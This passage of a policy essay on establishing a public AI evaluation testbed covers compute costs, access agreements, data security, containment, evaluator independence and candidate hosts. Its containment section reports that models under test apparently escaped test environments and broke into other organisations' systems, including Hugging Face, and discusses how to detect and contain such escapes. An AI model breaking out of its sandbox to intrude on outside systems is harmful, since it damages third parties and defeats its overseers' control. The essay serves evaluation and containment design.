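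Computing needs depend mostly on whether the system under test is a chatbot or an agent. In the comparison described earlier, where five laboratories each run a 200-question test four times, generating the answers would cost about $6,000. The simulated network attack in the Kimi K3 assessment had a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so ten attempts could use a billion. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, those ten attempts would cost one laboratory $5,000 for one model. If five laboratories each ran the set of ten attempts four times, this single task would cost up to $100,000.

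To run open-weight models itself, a testbed also needs suitable hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so the testbed would need at least eight of them. Most government laboratories could afford this, but many universities would struggle. The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers shared access to computing and data, could help universities take part. The House committee also approved a bill to put the resource into law.

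### Access to models

NIST has no general power to make a developer hand over a model, so the centre relies on agreements. Its slides from March 2026 describe two main kinds:

| Agreement | Partners | What the centre can get |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Three leading AI developers, the UK's AI Security Institute and the General Services Administration | Models before and after release, confidential exchange of results, and permission to attack a model despite its terms of service |
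| Cooperative research agreements and similar contracts | Scale AI, METR, RAND, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Illinois and others | Private benchmarks, company data, and the ability to share benchmarks that the centre has improved |

Not every partner provides everything listed in its row. Permission to attack matters because a company's ordinary terms may forbid the probing that a security test requires.

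Scale AI's February 2025 agreement, which led to DualChem, is an example of the second kind. Scale had experience building tests, and the government had expertise in the risks and could bring people together. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

These arrangements suit a one-off evaluation better than standards work. A memorandum between a developer and the centre doesn't automatically cover the other laboratories in a comparison, and they can't reproduce a score on a model they aren't allowed to use. A standards committee can also make little use of confidential results. For standards work, an agreement should give several named laboratories access to the same version of the model, keep that version available until the study ends, and allow the laboratories to publish item scores. Some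 developers will refuse these terms, in which case the testbed can develop the method on open-weight models and use the closed ones only as a final check.

Outside evaluators often get less than they need even for ordinary testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. According to Taylor, the government's first attempt had neither the funding nor the access to put teams inside the leading companies.

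The government has more leverage when it is the customer. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI models. Taylor would go further and have agencies require suppliers to submit evidence of what they checked, how they checked it and with what uncertainty. He points to FIPS 140, the federal standard for cryptographic products. NIST has run a programme since 1995 to confirm that products meet it, and the government's demand for validated products created a market for them. Such purchasing rules would also answer much of the objection that nobody has to adopt a testbed's standards, though they are less useful for models that no agency wants to buy.

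### When access produces evidence

In September 2026 several leading developers offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make the results of such access useful. The distinction between access and evidence is sound. An evaluator could spend a month inside a company, read whatever she liked and form a well-informed opinion, but a second evaluator would have no way to repeat the work.

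Access to an AI system yields evidence when testers have a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She worries that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science. A testbed could help develop such claims and methods for simpler properties. For example, five laboratories can test the claim that "the chatbot gives correct advice on at least 75% of questions drawn from last year's enquiries, under these settings". Nobody can yet write an equally testable claim about loss of control, so a testbed should probably not start there.

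But there is often no evidence without access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late, because some of the most serious risks arise while a company is developing the model or using it internally. Apollo sells evaluation services and would benefit from more of this work, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, because a standard for testing finished chatbots can't cover what happened during training.

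Companies' offers of access have been uneven. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. An institution shouldn't plan a long study around access that a company has announced but not yet put in a contract.

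On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would begin to use it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a test of hacking ability could help an attacker. But an outside laboratory can't check an unpublished metric for errors or find out whether its own results would agree, so the framework can't serve as a measurement standard while its details are undisclosed.

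Taylor proposes that the centre publish one tier of tests alongside the classified ones. He answers the objection that this tells adversaries what to evade by arguing that the encryption algorithms protecting federal systems are public and that people trust them for that reason. But publishing an encryption algorithm doesn't weaken it, because its security depends on a separate key, whereas a published test question can end up in training data. The method, metrics and marking rules are more like the algorithm, so the government could publish those and keep the questions secret.

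### Data security

A testbed holds secrets belonging to several parties. The developer wants to protect its model, and the host wants to protect its hidden questions from the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this two-way protection "mutual privacy" and argue that effective outside evaluation depends on it. The benefits office adds a third set of secrets, because last year's enquiries contain details of claimants' lives.

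A good first step is to collect and keep less data. The office can remove names and dates of birth before sending the questions, and the testbed can delete the raw enquiries once an expert has turned them into test items. Staff who can read the hidden questions don't need access to the model's weights. These measures don't require new technology, but someone must be responsible for checking them, and a small university group may not have such a person.

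### Containing the system under test

Besides the security measures above, which keep intruders out, a testbed needs measures to protect outsiders from the systems it tests. This became clear in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had gone beyond their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, a system got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. According to Taylor, Hugging Face found and stopped the break-in on its own, and OpenAI took another five days to realise that its test was the cause.

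In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz gives the companies credit for reporting the incidents but points out that nobody outside could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. A public testbed should meet a higher standard. If one of its tests affects another organisation, its operators should tell that organisation immediately and publish an account later.

In autumn 2026 the NIST centre released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The document covers evaluation as well as training, so it treats testing as an activity that can cause an incident.

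Before the first run, an institution needs to know who can stop a test at three in the morning, which outside addresses the system can reach and who checked this, and how staff will know that something has gone wrong. It can test the last of these by staging a harmless escape, such as having a script try to contact a server that the testbed owns, and timing how long staff take to notice, with five days being a clear failure.

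A record of no escapes is weak evidence that containment works, just as 300 harmless conversations are weak evidence that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. A study with 12,000 attempts would have nearly 120 escapes if the escape rate were just under 1%. The barrier therefore has to be secure by design, with no route to the internet unless a test requires one.

Isolation makes tests less realistic, but a good replica can restore some of the realism. To study whether attackers can hijack AI agents, the NIST centre built a copy of an office software suite from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. An agent can read email and edit documents there without touching anyone's real account. Building a replica like this takes far more work than connecting to a live service, but other laboratories can then use the same copy. The test method should specify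 how the agent is contained, since internet access can change its score.

A chatbot that only answers benefits questions doesn't need most of this. If the office later lets it update claimants' records, it does.

### Independence and public accountability

Developers and testing companies know more about AI systems than almost anyone else, so a host will want their help in building tests, but they also have a lot to gain from the results. A developer may suggest questions that suit its own model or argue against a metric on which it does badly, even in good faith. A testing company has an interest in showing that its tests are valuable. Scale's head of policy, for example, told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cares about, which may be a good offer but also promotes Scale's business.

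Ownership can create a further conflict. In June 2025, four months after Scale's partnership with the centre began, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale. Someone else should therefore check any comparison between Meta's models and its rivals', though the purchase isn't evidence that anything is wrong with DualChem.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes rules for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It says that leading AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. It also says the evaluator should keep full editorial control and publish its methods and the terms of its access. These rules would suit a testbed too, although a strict ban on other business might exclude most of the firms with enough experience.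 A testbed could let such firms write questions as long as they don't choose the final set, mark the answers or decide what to publish.

The host can also check whether a contributor's questions favour its own product. Suppose a supplier writes 40 of the 200 benefits questions, and its chatbot gets 90% of those right and 70% of the rest. The chatbot's overall score is 74%, four points higher than it would be without the supplier's questions. If the other chatbots don't do better on those 40 questions than on the rest, the host should drop them or report both scores.

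Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the leading AI companies and modelled on the US financial industry's self-regulator. Companies would volunteer their models for testing up to thirty days before release. The funding would probably be steadier than an annual appropriation, and the body could pay enough to compete for staff. Taylor objects that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". The objection is serious, though Taylor runs an AI company himself and wants Congress to fund the alternative. Industry money would be easier to accept if every company paid a fixed fee, the payments continued regardless of the results, and the companies had no say over the director or the tests.

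FIPS 140 shows that vendors can pay for testing without controlling the outcome. A vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test its product, and a government programme reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to validate the product. The laboratory still has a reason to please its customer, but it can't issue the final approval.

Government funding brings political pressure. If White House officials help to run the centre, readers may wonder whether it would publish a poor result for a company the administration favours. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the independence of private evaluators, as well as doubts about the state of the science. A government or private host can earn some trust by announcing each study before it starts and reporting every result, including those for methods that failed. It should also have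 a public procedure for challenging scores.

### Possible hosts

*Energy Department laboratories* have some of the world's fastest computers, and many of their staff have security clearances. The department already belongs to a federal task force on testing AI for national security risks, which the NIST centre leads. NIST (2026) announced in August that it had joined the Genesis Mission, the department's national programme on AI for science. These laboratories are the obvious place for tests that involve nuclear or classified information. They offer little that a cheaper host couldn't for testing a benefits chatbot, and security rules may keep out the foreign laboratories that an international standard needs.

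*National measurement institutes* are the best fit for the work of a testbed. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and France's Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) have long experience of estimating uncertainty and comparing results with counterparts abroad. NPL is also a partner in Britain's AI Standards Hub, which brings it into contact with the people who write standards. LNE has evaluated AI systems for years and certifies the processes companies use to develop them. It therefore has practical experience, but it also has paying customers with an interest in the standards. The institutes' main drawback is that they may lack early access to the most advanced models and the specialists needed to test agents safely.

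*AI security institutes* have both. The British and American institutes have tested unreleased models, and the International Network has given several institutes practice in finding out why their scores differ. But governments mainly want them to assess urgent risks, so a slow study of benefits advice will rarely take priority. They are also exposed to politics. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

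Universities can publish freely and study problems that no agency has asked about. The Princeton team ran 15 models repeatedly to study reliability, and its work is as close to a testbed study as much of what governments have done. But universities can struggle to maintain a testbed, because grants end and the doctoral students who understand the code graduate. Few departments are equipped to hold a developer's unreleased model or to contain an agent that is good at hacking.

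Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo can hire quickly and often know the newest systems best. The non-profits among them may have no product to sell, but they still depend on developers for access and on donors or clients for money. A funder can cause problems even for a respected evaluator, as Epoch AI found with FrontierMath, where many of the mathematicians didn't know about OpenAI's role. These organisations would be valuable participants in a comparison, but making one of them the permanent keeper of a standard would be risky.

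Any of these hosts could seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body checks whether a laboratory has competent staff, suitable equipment, validated methods and safeguards for its impartiality, and whether it evaluates the uncertainty of its results. Accreditation covers a stated list of tests. It would address many of the faults in current AI evaluation, such as unreported settings and scores without a margin of error.

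Accreditation can't establish whether a test measures the right thing. A laboratory could run a benefits test very well even if all the questions were on the office's public website. Accreditation also takes time and money, which favours large laboratories, and frequent changes to a method can require repeated reviews. During development, a testbed would do better to use ISO/IEC 17025 as a checklist and leave accreditation until the method is stable. In the US, NIST runs a national accreditation programme for laboratories. If NIST also wrote the AI method and used it to test products, it would be judging its own work, so a different body should accredit at least NIST's own laboratory.

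No single institution has everything a testbed needs, and a comparison between laboratories requires several. A measurement institute could lead the study and maintain the method, while a security institute arranges access and contains the riskier systems. A university and a private evaluator could then repeat the tests from the written instructions. Because they work differently, they would be more likely to find what the instructions left out.
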